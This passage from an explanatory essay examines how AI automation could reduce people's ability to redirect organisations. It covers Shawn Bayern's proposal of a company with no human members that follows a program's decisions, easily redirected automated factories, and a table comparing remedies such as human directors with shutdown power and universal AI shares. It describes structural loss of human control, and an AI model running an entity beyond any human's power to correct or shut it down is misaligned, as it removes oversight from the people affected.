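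An entity with no human owners would be especially hard to redirect, because no shareholder could vote for a different policy. The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that such an entity may already be possible. Someone could set up a limited liability company, bind it by agreement to follow a program's decisions, and then leave it with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, but these don't clearly stop an ordinary company from doing whatever a program decides. A more direct safeguard would be to require every company to have human directors with the power to shut it down.

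### Who can still change the goal

Automation could make some organisations easier to redirect. The directors of a fully automated dye factory could change its goal by rewriting an instruction, without retraining or persuading 200 employees. If the AI model running the factory follows the new instruction, the whole factory changes at once. People as a group would benefit only if they had some control over those who write the instructions, since a dictator could also easily redirect an automated army.

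| Remedy | What it helps people to change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Personal AI representatives | Payoffs, and who decides where people have votes | Companies and states can afford better ones |
| Required human decisions | Who decides | Officials may approve decisions without checking them |
| Legal entities for AI agents | Payoffs | They may have no human owners to persuade or replace |
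| Taxes on AI revenue | Payoffs | People may come to depend on the state |
| Shares in AI companies for everyone | The goal and who decides | Owners can lose power as the economy changes |

Giving everyone shares in AI companies would preserve the most human influence. Citizens would receive some of the profit and could vote for a different goal or different directors. But they would still have to coordinate, and fund managers might cast their votes for them. Owning property also doesn't guarantee lasting power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who were rich at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs.

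Kulveit's best guess is that people will need something like a state that aims to strengthen its citizens' power. Such a state could tax AI companies, enforce rules about human decisions and limit how much the richest could gain from having better representatives. But by his own argument, a state that no longer needs its citizens has less reason to do any of this. Norway's experience with oil suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in the source of revenue if they are in place before it happens. People who want board seats, shares or legal rights in an automated economy will therefore find it easier to get them while employers and governments still need their work and taxes.
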